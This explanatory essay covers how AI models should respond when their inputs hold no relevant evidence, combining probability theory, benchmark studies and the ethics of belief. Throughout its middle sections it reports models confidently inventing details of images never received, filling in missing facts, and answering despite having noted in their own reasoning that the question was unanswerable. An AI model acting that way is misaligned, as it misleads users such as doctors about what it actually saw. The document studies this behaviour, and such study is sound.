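# What an AI should assert when its inputs contain no relevant evidence

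## What does it mean for a model's input to contain no relevant evidence?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text in reply to a user's input, which may be a question alone or a question with images, documents or tables of data. Users often ask questions that the accompanying material does not settle. For example, an image may have failed to upload, or a contract may have no clause on the subject of the question. The model still produces a reply. Deciding what it should say is partly an old philosophical problem about when to withhold belief and what entitles a speaker to state something as fact. It is also an engineering problem, because the people who train and score these models decide which replies to reward.

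In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a language model to read scans. A doctor types "What does this chest X-ray show?" and attaches the file. The upload fails without an error message, so the model receives only the question. Its only other information comes from training on the hospital's records, from which it learned that 70% of the scans doctors send it are normal.

This kind of fault is ordinary, though the hospital is made up. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), a paper on catching such failures, gives as examples a program that omits the image field from its request and an image file that does not load. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that when leading models were asked about images nobody had provided, they confidently described them more than 60% of the time on average. The researchers call this behavior a mirage. They argue that a model basing its answers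 on its input would decline and ask for the missing image.

### Where background knowledge comes from

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous quantity of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early predictions are close to random. Training adjusts the model's weights, the large sets of numbers that determine its output, until plausible continuations such as "right", "around" or "back" become likely. OpenAI says the weights hold patterns rather than copies of the text.

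A model can already answer questions through this kind of prediction. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, gives the example of an unfinished sentence about the actress who played Rose in the film *Titanic*. The most likely next words are the actress's name. Nothing in the sentence reveals that name, so the model can only get it from what it learned earlier.

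Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical sequence in which developers first train the model on examples of good replies to instructions, then on human judgments of which replies are better, and more recently on problems where a program can check the answer and reward a correct one. Anthropic gives the same two-stage outline for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026.

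*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard training data for models that read images contain no missing or mismatched images, so training never determines what a model should output when it meets one. If an upload fails and the model is asked "What does this chest X-ray show?", it may describe a chest X-ray anyway, because a description is a fluent continuation of the question.

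### A definition of relevant evidence

The input is everything a model receives for a task: the prompt, files, images, retrieved documents and the results of any tools it uses. Background knowledge is what the model learned in training, which it can use regardless of the input. In the hospital example, the doctor's sentence is the input and the 70% figure is background knowledge.

Relevant evidence is information that changes how probable an answer is, given what the model already had to go on. Write h for a hypothesis, e for the new information, b for the background knowledge, and P(h | b) for the probability of h given b. Then e is relevant to h, given b, when

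P(h | e and b) ≠ P(h | b).

A piece of information e counts in favor of a hypothesis h if it raises the probability of h, and against h if it lowers that probability. If e leaves the probability unchanged, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation calls it "relevance-neutral". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* describes the idea that evidence for a claim is whatever makes it more probable as the most widely accepted probabilistic account.

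Let h be "this patient's scan is normal", so that P(h | b) is 0.70. Suppose the scan arrives and shows a kind of shadow that appears in 60% of abnormal scans and 5% of normal ones. Out of 1,000 scans, 35 of the 700 normal ones and 180 of the 300 abnormal ones have the shadow. The probability that this scan is normal drops to 35/215, or about 0.16, so the shadow is relevant evidence. The doctor's sentence on its own leaves the probability at 0.70, assuming that doctors are equally likely to type it about sick and healthy patients and that uploads fail equally often for both. Otherwise, receiving the sentence without a scan would itself be evidence.

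The same sentence is excellent evidence about the upload, though. If a message mentions an X-ray but comes with no file, the upload almost certainly failed. Information is always relevant or irrelevant to a particular question, so an input that doesn't help answer the doctor's question can still settle whether there is an X-ray to read.

Ahmed and colleagues use an averaged version of the definition, the conditional mutual information I(A; V | Q), which measures how much the image V reduces uncertainty about the answer A once the question Q is known. If the answers are split 70–30 between normal and abnormal, the uncertainty is 0.88 bits. A scan that settled the answer would remove all of it, and an absent scan removes none. They also prove that when this quantity is small across a training dataset, the best model that ignores every image does almost as well in training as the best model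 that uses them.

Philosophers have raised objections to defining evidence through changes in probability, and two of them affect how to apply the definition here. The first comes from Peter Achinstein. Steve, an Olympic swimmer in fine shape, is doing training laps. This makes it slightly more probable that he drowned than if he had stayed out of the water, yet it seems to be no reason at all to think he did. The case suggests that some information can change a probability without being evidence. It doesn't show that information can be evidence when it changes no probability, as in the case of the failed upload.

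Clark Glymour's "problem of old evidence" applies more directly. Once a reasoner is certain of e, P(h | e and b) and P(h | b) are equal, so anything the reasoner already knows stops counting as evidence. A model that has read its input is in that position. We can avoid the problem here by letting b stand for the information the model had before it received the input.

Relevance is also different from high probability. An answer can be likely without any support from the input, as "normal" is when there is no scan at all and its probability is still 0.70. Evidence can also strongly support an answer that remains unlikely. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a positive test for a very rare disease is highly relevant to whether the patient has the disease, but can still leave it improbable.

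This is why "no evidence in the input" rarely means "no evidence at all". The assistant still has its base rate, the overall share of normal scans. If it had lacked the hospital's records, the 70% figure would itself have counted as relevant evidence. The wording of a question often carries information too. Asadi and colleagues gave models test questions without the images. One question asked what type of fracture was visible in a chest X-ray, and somebody who asks that has probably seen a fracture. They also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a large chest X-ray test, with every X-ray removed. Using only the text, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on questions it had not seen before.

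### Four cases

An input can lack relevant evidence in several ways, and they call for different replies.

The input may be missing, as when a doctor asks about a scan that failed to upload. The doctor still has the scan and the question has an answer, so the model could probably give it if the doctor sent the file again. The same is true if the image arrives blank.

The input may arrive in full but lack the information needed to answer the question. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of an owner whose dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give her. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't included. Background knowledge about how much dogs weigh would narrow the range, but nobody should dose an animal from it. Researchers often build test questions of this kind by removing information from answerable ones. *Load-Bearing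 Context* (2026) removes a single example from each of a set of solvable language puzzles, so that every unanswerable puzzle has a solvable counterpart.

An input can look relevant to a question but contain no information that helps answer it. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) showed models a professional-looking panel of market data, with closing prices, moving averages and momentum indicators, and asked whether the asset's price would be higher some weeks later. In one version, every figure came from a different date, and the figures were adjusted to agree with one another so that nothing looked wrong. Such a panel is useless for the forecast, but panels of the same type fully answer other questions Aggarwal asked, such as whether a momentum indicator was above 42.6.

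Another patient's X-ray, sent to the radiology assistant by mistake, poses the same problem. Ahmed and colleagues train the model to say that a blank image is blank, but that a wrong image of the right type does not show what the question is about. People also find wrong images of the right type harder than blank ones. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 such cases, compared with 13 of 140 with blank images.

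Finally, the answer may not be knowable yet. For example, nobody can know today whether a fair coin will land heads tomorrow, and no file, search or further detail would help. Aggarwal calls such questions aleatoric and contrasts them with epistemic ones, which some missing fact would answer. Real examples are seldom this clear-cut. Aggarwal includes questions about rain ten days ahead but concedes that forecasts at that range have modest skill, so a model that repeats the forecast may be behaving correctly.

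The last two cases are separate faults, though they can occur together. With the market panel, the figures are uninformative and the future price is close to a coin flip anyway. The misdirected X-ray is also uninformative, but the doctor can learn the answer by finding the right file. The coin's outcome is unpredictable even without a misleading display.

### Conflicting and evenly balanced evidence

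Conflicting evidence can change the probability of an answer, so it differs from having no relevant evidence, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the X-ray is still missing, but two radiologists' independent reports on it did arrive. One calls the scan normal and the other reports pneumonia. If the first radiologist is four times as likely to write "normal" about a normal scan as about an abnormal one, that report alone would raise the probability of a normal scan from 0.70 to 0.90. If the second is ten times as likely to report pneumonia when the scan is abnormal as when it is normal, the two reports together lower the probability from 0.70 to 0.48.

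If the radiologists are equally good, the report of pneumonia also carries a factor of four, and alone it would lower the probability to 0.37. Together the reports cancel exactly, and the probability is 0.70 again, the same as after the failed upload. To distinguish the two situations, we have to apply the definition to the parts of the input rather than only to the whole, because each report alone would change the probability. An input contains no relevant evidence only if no part of it, alone or in combination with other parts, would change the probability.

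The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, alongside relevance-neutrality, a second sense of "neutral", in which the evidence leaves a claim exactly as likely to be true as false. A murky scan that lowered the assistant's probability from 0.70 to 0.50 would be neutral in this second sense, but it would still be relevant because it changed the probability. A missing scan would leave the probability at 0.70.

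### What the model can reply

With no X-ray in front of it, the radiology assistant has at least these replies open to it:

- a flat answer: "The scan is normal."
- a flagged guess, offered as the best available answer without a claim to know it: "I can't see a scan, but my guess would be that it's normal."
- a probability: "There is a 70% chance that this scan is normal."
- a general statement about base rates: "About 70% of the scans I receive are normal."
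- a report that the input is missing: "No image arrived."
- a request for it: "Please send the X-ray again."

They can be combined, most obviously as a report followed by a request. Which ones make sense depends on the case. "No image arrived" would be false if the doctor had sent the wrong patient's X-ray, and a model has nothing to request from someone who asks how a coin will land tomorrow. Some models can also use tools, and Aggarwal's study let them search the web before answering. A search might find a fact that a document omits, but it will not find a price from next month.

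*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes a model that answers without enough knowledge as, in effect, answering a different question from the one the user asked. The flat answer, "The scan is normal", would be right 70% of the time and is a reasonable response to "What do scans here usually show?", but the model presents it as a finding about one patient. The base-rate statement answers the general question openly, and the assistant's background knowledge fully supports it. A mirage goes further than the flat answer by adding invented details, such as clear lungs or a shadow on the left side.

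Abstention is a reply that gives no answer to the question. The report and the request are abstentions, while the flat answer, the guess and the probability are answers of varying strength. The base-rate statement is a borderline case, because it gives no verdict on this scan but a hurried reader may take one from it. Many researchers define abstention more broadly. Kirichenko and colleagues count any response that refrains from answering directly, including one that communicates uncertainty or caveats, and *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts hedging and requests for clarification as well as "I don't know". By that standard the flagged guess could count as an abstention, so behavior that earns a high abstention rate on one test may be scored as guessing on a stricter one.

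A model can also over-abstain, which means declining to answer questions it could have answered correctly. A program that declined every question would get a perfect score on a test with only unanswerable questions, so Aggarwal included questions that can be answered from the market panel.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove correct. If the assistant says "70% likely to be normal" after each of 1,000 failed uploads, and 700 of those scans turn out to be normal, it is perfectly calibrated. The models in Aggarwal's stock-market test were poorly calibrated. When they put the chance of a price rise at 55–65%, the price rose only 35% of the time. But an assistant can be well calibrated without any evidence about the individual case. It would give the same 70% for a healthy patient and for one with a collapsed lung, so the number would not help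 a doctor decide whom to treat first.

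## What do models say today when the evidence is missing or uninformative?

Many models answer anyway. They describe images they never received, fill in facts that a question leaves out, and make forecasts from data with no predictive value. How often they do this varies widely by model and prompt. Changing the prompt can move the same model from almost never abstaining to abstaining more than half the time. On one set of questions with unpredictable answers, two models answered every time and another never did.

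### Images that never arrived

The figure of more than 60% for descriptions of absent images comes from Phantom-0, a test that Asadi and colleagues published in March 2026. It has 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories across medicine, science, art and everyday scenes, with no images attached. The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They added no instructions, except that a few ambiguous questions, such as one about the phase of the moon, ended with "Answer based on the image." GPT-5 then graded the replies. A reply counted as a mirage only if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty, so the figure excludes hedged descriptions.

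The invented details are often precise. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate number and a count of 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. When asked to interpret a chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a report in the standard radiology format, stating that there was no acute abnormality. A doctor whose image had failed to upload could not have told that report from a real one.

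When the researchers repeated the test and told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence in the data, the problem got worse, and most models produced mirages 90–100% of the time. Testers commonly use this kind of instruction because it improves accuracy when there is an image. Perhaps it acts as a further signal that an image exists.

Mirages were less frequent in the companies' own chat apps than in their APIs, the interfaces other software uses to call a model. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt removed the difference. The lower rate in chat apps is little reassurance for the imaginary hospital, because its software would probably use an API and might well add such a line automatically.

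When models invent medical images, they also tend to report disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of absent image, including a chest X-ray, a brain scan and a photograph of a mole, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but Gemini named a disease more often, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. So a mirage doesn't have to reflect the base rate. At a hospital where 70% of scans are normal, a model that guessed the most common result in the records would say "normal" every time, while one that invents an image may report a tumor. However, this result comes from one model. The researchers also told it that an image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis", which encourages it to name a disease.

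Later studies found similar rates when inputs were present but useless. In June 2026, *Detect Before You Leap* reported mirage rates of 57.3–75.0% for 14 models on 19,004 samples that included blank, noisy and unrelated images. In October 2026, Ahmed and colleagues found rates of 45.0–88.2% across ten models before any corrective training. They graded factual accuracy more strictly, using an automated judge to compare each reply with a caption of the image the model had received, and they checked the judge against 420 human labels.

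Developers report much better results on their own tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the first half of 2026, has a section on "input hallucinations", meaning replies that misrepresent what the model has been given. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of those results, describes two sets of 500 prompts. Prompts in the first set refer to missing attachments or contain unfilled placeholders, and those in the second call for tools the model doesn't have. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything on 93.8% of the first set and 84.8% of the second. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91.8% on the first set. For Claude Sonnet 5, released on June 30, 2026, Anthropic reported that hallucination had "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6.

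The 6–8% failure rate can't be compared directly with the 60% rate, because the prompts differ and Asadi and colleagues tested only questions about images. Newer models may well be better at noticing a missing file, but in the Phantom-0 results, some newer versions had higher mirage rates than older versions of the same model.

### High scores without the images

A model that invents an image can still give the right answer. Asadi and colleagues asked four models the questions from six standard image and video tests, with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across the tests, with medical tests at the upper end. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, GPT-5.1 got 61.5% right with the images and 43.8% without, so it kept 71% of its accuracy.

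Some of that is luck. MicroVQA questions have five options, so random guessing would get 20% right, which is about a third of GPT-5.1's score. On VQA-RAD, a radiology test with yes-or-no questions, guessing would get half right. The instructions for all six tests also required an answer to every question, so we learn much more from the experiment about how little the tests depend on their images than about how readily a model would abstain if allowed to.

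The text-only model that beat radiologists on chest X-ray questions is the extreme case. It has 3 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models, which it also beat. Asadi and colleagues trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from the public part of the test. Its written explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations. It learned how this test's questions are put together, and there is no reason to expect that to help with a patient.

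Asadi and colleagues then gave GPT-5.1 the image-free questions from three of the tests again, this time telling it that the image had been removed and asking for a best guess and a reason. Accuracy fell on all three tests. On MMMU-Pro, which covers university subjects, GPT-5.1 did worse with the added instruction in 23 subject categories, better in 5 and equally well in 2.

The researchers take this as a hint that the model works in two ways. It may draw on hidden patterns in the questions when it answers as if the image were present, and reason more cautiously from the explicit text when it answers as if guessing. They acknowledge that they inferred this from the scores and did not observe the mechanism.

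Other, more mundane explanations are possible. The added instruction asked for a written reason as well as a guess, which could change the answers by itself. It also made the prompt look less like an ordinary test question, which could matter if a model has seen parts of these public tests in training. Just naming the test in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the two tests where the researchers tried it. With one model, three tests and one wording of the instruction, we can't separate these possibilities.

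Whatever its cause, the drop doesn't justify letting a model pretend it has seen an image. The extra accuracy appears on published tests whose questions contain exploitable patterns, and a doctor's one-line question after a failed upload contains few of them. When an answer is labeled as a guess, the doctor also knows that the model had no scan to examine. The result matters more to people who build tests. They often look for questions that need no image by asking a model to guess without it, and that method will miss some of those questions.

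Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean. The tester first gives every model it is comparing the questions without their images, and doesn't tell the models that the images are missing. The tester then removes every question that at least one model answered correctly, and runs the models on the remaining questions with the images. With three models, this eliminated 74–77% of the questions in each of three tests. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA and from 76.0% to 67.1% on MMMU-Pro, and the ranking of the models changed on two of the three tests.

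B-Clean discards many questions that do need the image, because if three models guessed independently and at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions. It also keeps the questions whose wording leads models to a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from random guessing on MicroVQA. The researchers warn against reading the new scores as absolute measures and recommend them only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering.

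### A black screen with the sound on

In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (November 2025), Chen, Chakka and colleagues tested models that process video and sound together. They took 658 short clips in which a visible object makes a sound, such as a barking dog, and replaced every frame with black but left the sound on. They then asked the models which class best described the visual content. The only correct option was "None of the above".

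When given sound but no picture, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the option that named no object in 3% of trials. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model chose it in 11% and 15% of trials. ChatBridge, an older open model, did best among the unmodified models, at 56%. The reverse test, with the picture on and the sound replaced by silence, was harder still, and Gemini 2.0 Flash recognized the silence in 1% of trials.

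Unlike the questions in Phantom-0, these inputs contained some relevant evidence. Barking means there is probably a dog, so "dog" would be a sensible answer to "What was probably in front of the camera?" But the question was about what the video shows, and the screen was black. The models answered from the audio instead, without saying so.

Chen and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen model on clips with mismatched pictures and sounds, so that it had to answer visual questions from the picture and audio questions from the sound. The model learned not to infer a picture from a sound. Its score on the black videos rose from 11% to 90%, although the training included neither black videos nor the "None of the above" option. But it still inferred sounds from pictures, and its score on the silent videos fell from 10% to zero.

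### Questions that leave out something essential

A missing fact, like the dog's weight in the prednisone example, is harder to notice than a missing file because the question still looks complete. AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues released in June 2025, collects 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The questions have missing details, no known answer, false premises or unclear intentions, or they ask about matters of opinion or events too recent for the model to know about. For the missing-details category, Kirichenko and colleagues took math and science problems and deleted everything before the final question.

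One study tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 and measured how often each abstained when it should. Results ranged from nearly perfect on a set of well-known unknowns to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Size made almost no difference. Meta's Llama 3.1 did about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion. The models rarely abstained when they should have answered, so their main fault was answering too much.

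Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. Surprisingly, the reasoning versions solved problems better but abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even on math and science, the subjects their training had focused on, and often made up the missing part of a problem and then solved it. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy further, but it abstained about as often as before on one math test and less often on another.

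Much of the models' doubt appeared in their reasoning text, where they wrote that something was unclear or missing before giving a definite answer anyway. The researchers suspect this happens because training rewards correct final answers, which teaches a model always to produce one. They found some support for this in Tülu 3, a model whose developers published a copy from each stage of post-training. Training on example replies and on human preferences mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing details. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, made abstention worse.

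A system prompt listing the situations in which to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models, with little increase in over-abstention. However, the study's automated grader agreed with human labels only 88% of the time, and the clean comparison between reasoning and ordinary versions covers only two pairs of models. Results for OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model whose effort users can adjust, were mixed. All of these models are now old, so the 24% may not hold for reasoning models in use in December 2026.

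### Evidence that is damaged or contradictory

Evidence can also be damaged or contradictory. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, April 2026) introduced MM-AQA, a test with 2,079 questions, about half of them unanswerable. The researchers made the unanswerable questions by altering answerable ones in 22 ways, such as covering or blurring part of a picture, hiding pages of a document, changing numbers in a table, or adding a caption that contradicted the text. The material came from university exam questions with figures and from long documents.

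The study tested three models with two kinds of prompt. The standard prompt allowed the models to abstain but did not encourage it, and the other strongly urged them to abstain when unsure and warned of consequences for wrong answers. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| Model | Exam questions, standard prompt | Exam questions, urged to abstain | Documents, standard prompt | Documents, urged to abstain |
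|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 41.7% | 17.0% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 37.2% | 2.0% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 4.0% | 18.2% | 3.6% | 37.9% |

With the stronger prompt, accuracy on the answerable questions fell by a few percentage points at most in nearly every case, and it rose slightly for Qwen on the documents. The models could evidently detect many of the gaps, since a few sentences of instruction were enough to make them abstain where they had answered with the standard prompt.

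Madhusudhan and colleagues compared how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained under different kinds of damage to the evidence when it was urged to abstain. In the documents, it abstained on 86% of questions whose evidence had been removed, 71% of those with corrupted evidence, and 38% of those with a contradictory caption or unit. The researchers conclude that models abstain when evidence is absent but try to reconcile evidence that is degraded or contradictory.

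The prompts explain at least part of the difference from Phantom-0, where models confidently described images that were entirely absent, because nobody urged those models to abstain. On the exam questions, abstention also varied with the kind of damage. When part of a picture was masked or cropped away, Sonnet 4.5 abstained only 26% of the time, less than for any other kind of damage, although the evidence was just as absent as on a hidden page. It abstained most often, 78% of the time, when the question had been rewritten to ask for something impossible. Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that abstention depends on how plainly the input reveals the problem. A picture with a piece missing still looks like a picture, so the model answers from what is left.

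Adding a second copy of the model to check the first one's answers raised abstention a great deal, reaching 95% for Sonnet 4.5 on the documents. But the checker also rejected good answers, and accuracy on answerable questions dropped from about 65% to 46%. No arrangement of models got above 65% on both answerable and unanswerable questions.

Before including a question in the test, the researchers had two models judge whether it could be answered, and they discarded it if both gave a justified answer. These models came from the same families as the ones tested later. So for most of the unanswerable questions that remained, at least one of the two had recognized that the question was unanswerable when asked to check. Models from the same families then answered nearly all of these questions under the standard prompt.

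### Data that look informative

In August 2026, Aggarwal studied this gap between recognizing a problem and acting on it, using questions that no amount of data could settle. The main experiment had 40 cases, and in each one Aggarwal asked models whether a stock's price would be higher ten trading days later. All the dates fell after the models' training data ended, and the price rose in half of the cases. The prompt told the model to act as an analyst with a client, and it could answer with a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal counts any choice to answer as a "commitment", whatever the probability.

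Twelve leading models took the test under several conditions.

| What the model received | Share of replies that answered |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| The question and two past prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel belonging to a different company | 3.5% |
| A full panel, with an instruction to be thorough | 47.6% |
| A full panel, with an instruction to judge first whether the question is knowable | 10.2% |

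The models were not simply confused by the panels. In related tests on cryptocurrency, sports and weather, Aggarwal paired the same panels with answerable questions. The 12 models never declined to answer, and only one of their 859 answers was wrong. They also gave few answers when shown a different company's panel, because they recognized it as useless.

Real market data might contain a faint signal that justifies answering, so Aggarwal ran a separate experiment with invented data. The rates are lower overall because it used 24 other events. The models answered 24.5% of the time when given a short panel of prices and two indicators, and 37.6% of the time when given a full panel of real data. The rate was 38.3% when six indicators came from the wrong date and 36.8% when every number on the panel was false.

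No model could have detected the substitution, so we can't blame the models for treating real and false panels alike. But they answered more often with a full panel even when it held no information about the question, so the look of the panel must have been enough to prompt answers, without any faint signal in the data. In a smaller test with seven models and cryptocurrency prices, the answer rate also rose with the number of indicators, from 0% with none to 5% with two, 32% with four and 50% with seven.

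The averages combine models that behaved very differently. In the experiment with invented data, three models, all Anthropic's, accounted for nearly all of the effect. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 4% of the time with the short panel, 63% with the full one and 71% with the false indicators. Three other models, two of them OpenAI's, almost always answered, whichever panel they were given. Four never answered, though one mostly produced output that Aggarwal's program couldn't read. Aggarwal warns against treating the average as a fact about leading models in general.

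A single model's results depend on the questions. On the cryptocurrency, sports and weather questions with the most data, GPT-5.4 and its smaller version answered every time, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 86% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. In the experiment with invented data, Haiku answered 46% of the time with a full real panel and Opus only 13%. A ranking of models from one such test would have been nearly useless for predicting the ranking on the next. Capability doesn't explain the pattern, since the smaller Haiku did better than Opus on the first set of questions and worse on the second.

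In the three additional subjects, answer rates rose with the amount of data, from 9% to 35% for cryptocurrency, 4% to 37% for sports and 9% to 56% for weather. Aggarwal considers the weather result the weakest because a model that repeats the rain forecast on the panel may be right to do so, and there was no record of whether it rained.

### Did the models know better?

Aggarwal asked the models to classify each stock question before acting. With the full panel, they classified it as unpredictable 90% of the time. Across the conditions with and without a panel, they went on to answer a question they had called unpredictable in only 4 of 910 cases. Aggarwal concludes that the models already have the necessary judgment but don't normally use it when deciding whether to answer.

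The instruction may also have worked as a hint, since mentioning that a question could be unknowable suggests that this one might be. In pilot runs, Aggarwal found that offering "unknowable" as an explicit option was enough to suppress the effect. But the hint can't fully explain the result. If the instruction had only made the models more likely to decline questions in general, they would also have declined more answerable ones, and Aggarwal found no measurable increase in that.

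Counting every answer as a commitment raises the rate a lot, because most of the probabilities were close to 50%. If only those at least 15 points away from 50% had counted, the rate with a full panel would have been 7.5% instead of 54.0%. On average, the stated probability was 4.7 points from 50% when the model saw the question alone and 7.7 points with the full panel. A client who hears "54% likely to rise" has not been misled much, and someone who thinks a model should always give a probability could call that a reasonable reply.

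Aggarwal found that the models' small departures from 50% made their forecasts worse. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, was 0.281. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time would have scored 0.250. The models tended to follow recent price movements and agreed with one another about 90% of the time, so they were mostly making the same mistake. With only 40 cases, the result may reflect the market in those weeks as much as the models. But it does show that agreement among several models is poor evidence that there is a good basis for any of their answers.

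### Training a small model to decline

If models already recognize unpredictable questions, we should be able to train them to act on that. Aggarwal tried this with a small open model, Qwen 2.5 3B. The training set had 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers, and none about stocks, cryptocurrency or weather. Half of the unpredictable cases came with an impressive but useless panel. Aggarwal paired each of these with a case whose panel did answer the question, so that the model couldn't succeed by declining whenever it saw a panel.

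The trained model answered none of the 40 original stock questions, with or without a panel, and instead declined or asked to search. The 12 leading models had an answer rate of 54.0%. The trained model still answered every answerable question in the matching control set. Aggarwal ran the training six times in all and tested each version on cryptocurrency, sports and weather. In every subject, the models' refusal rate was at least 62 percentage points higher on unpredictable questions than on answerable ones, and often 100 points higher.

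A model could have got a perfect score on these questions by declining any that contained the word "will", because the unpredictable ones were about the future and the answerable ones about the present. Aggarwal therefore wrote new questions that broke this pattern. Some were about the future but answerable, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour. Others were about the present but unanswerable, such as what a covered die shows. The trained model declined none of the new answerable questions and all of the unanswerable ones. It may still have been relying on words like "fair" and "covered", which appear in many of the unanswerable questions, though the market panels contain no such words.

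The training failed when the prompt asked only for a decision and a probability. The models stopped writing out their reasoning, and their accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78%. On the unpredictable questions, most versions still didn't answer, but many asked for a web search that couldn't help. Versions trained on a slightly smaller set, with 24 sports cases removed, were less reliable. One of them answered all 48 cryptocurrency and weather questions that came with a full panel, and its probabilities were further from 50% than the leading models' had been.

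The trained models also became overconfident about questions they could answer. Under the restrictive format, they reported an average confidence of 84% but were right 57% of the time. Aggarwal attributes this to the training examples, which contained only two probabilities, 90% for yes and 10% for no. The models had learned when to decline, but not how to express partial confidence.

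## Does having no evidence require suspending judgment?

Researchers who test models usually score abstention as the correct reply when the evidence leaves a question open. That standard resembles an older claim about belief, that someone with no evidence on a question ought to suspend judgment, which means taking a neutral attitude to it and neither believing nor disbelieving any answer. Because abstaining is a reply rather than a state of mind, a model could abstain without having any attitude to the question. The claim about belief holds up fairly well if it is limited to people who have taken up the question and whose background knowledge also leaves it open.

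### The evidentialist argument

The best-known ancient advocates of suspending judgment were the Pyrrhonian skeptics, whose methods survive in the writings of Sextus Empiricus. When tempted to settle a question, they built arguments for the opposite side or reminded themselves that experts disagreed. McGrath, in *Being Neutral*, describes them as putting off judgment and investigating further until they were in a good enough position to judge.

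In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician Clifford argued that suspending judgment is a moral duty when evidence is insufficient. He imagines a shipowner about to send an old ship to sea with emigrants on board. The owner has heard doubts about whether the ship is seaworthy, and an overhaul would be expensive. He sincerely convinces himself that it is safe because it has survived many storms and he trusts in Providence. The ship sinks. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths, and would hold him just as guilty if the ship had arrived, because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford's general rule is that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

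Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, defended a version without the moral duty. They hold that an attitude to a claim is justified for a person at a given time if and only if it fits the evidence the person has at that time. Their example of suspension is the claim that the number of ducks in existence is even. Our evidence makes an odd number equally likely, so neither belief nor disbelief is justified. They add that a person "epistemically ought" to have whichever attitude fits, so suspension is required wherever it is the justified attitude. Applied to someone with no evidence, their view gives this argument:

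1. The justified attitude to a claim is the one that fits one's evidence.
2. An absence of evidence supports neither the claim nor its denial.
3. When the evidence supports neither, the attitude that fits is suspension.

Therefore, someone with no evidence ought to suspend judgment.

This "ought" doesn't imply that people can choose their beliefs. Feldman and Conee describe a man whose uncontrollable desire for attention makes him believe, with no evidence, that he is being spied on. He doesn't deserve blame, but his belief is still unjustified.

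Feldman and Conee's principle also doesn't require anyone to look for more evidence. They discuss Hilary Kornblith's example of a young physicist who is too pleased with his own talk to hear a senior colleague's devastating objection. If he is completely unaware of it, they say, he is as justified in believing his theory as he was before the talk, whatever we think of his character. Clifford cares about how a belief came about and would probably be less forgiving. In the failed X-ray upload, Feldman and Conee's principle covers what attitude the doctor should take to the missing scan, but not whether to send it again.

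### Can anything other than evidence justify a belief?

William James attacked Clifford's rule in an 1896 lecture, *The Will to Believe*, which starts by classifying the choices, or "options", we face between hypotheses. An option is live if both hypotheses strike the person as real possibilities. It is forced if the person can't avoid choosing. "Take your umbrella or go without it" isn't forced, because you can stay at home, but "accept this truth or go without it" is. An option is momentous if the opportunity is unique, the stakes are high and the decision can't be reversed. James's example is an invitation to join a North Pole expedition.

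James argues that when an option has all three features and the intellect cannot settle it, our "passional nature" (our hopes, fears and other non-intellectual leanings) may and must decide. He holds that keeping the question open would itself be a passional decision, with the same risk of missing the truth. His main concern was religious belief, where he thought waiting for proof could mean waiting forever.

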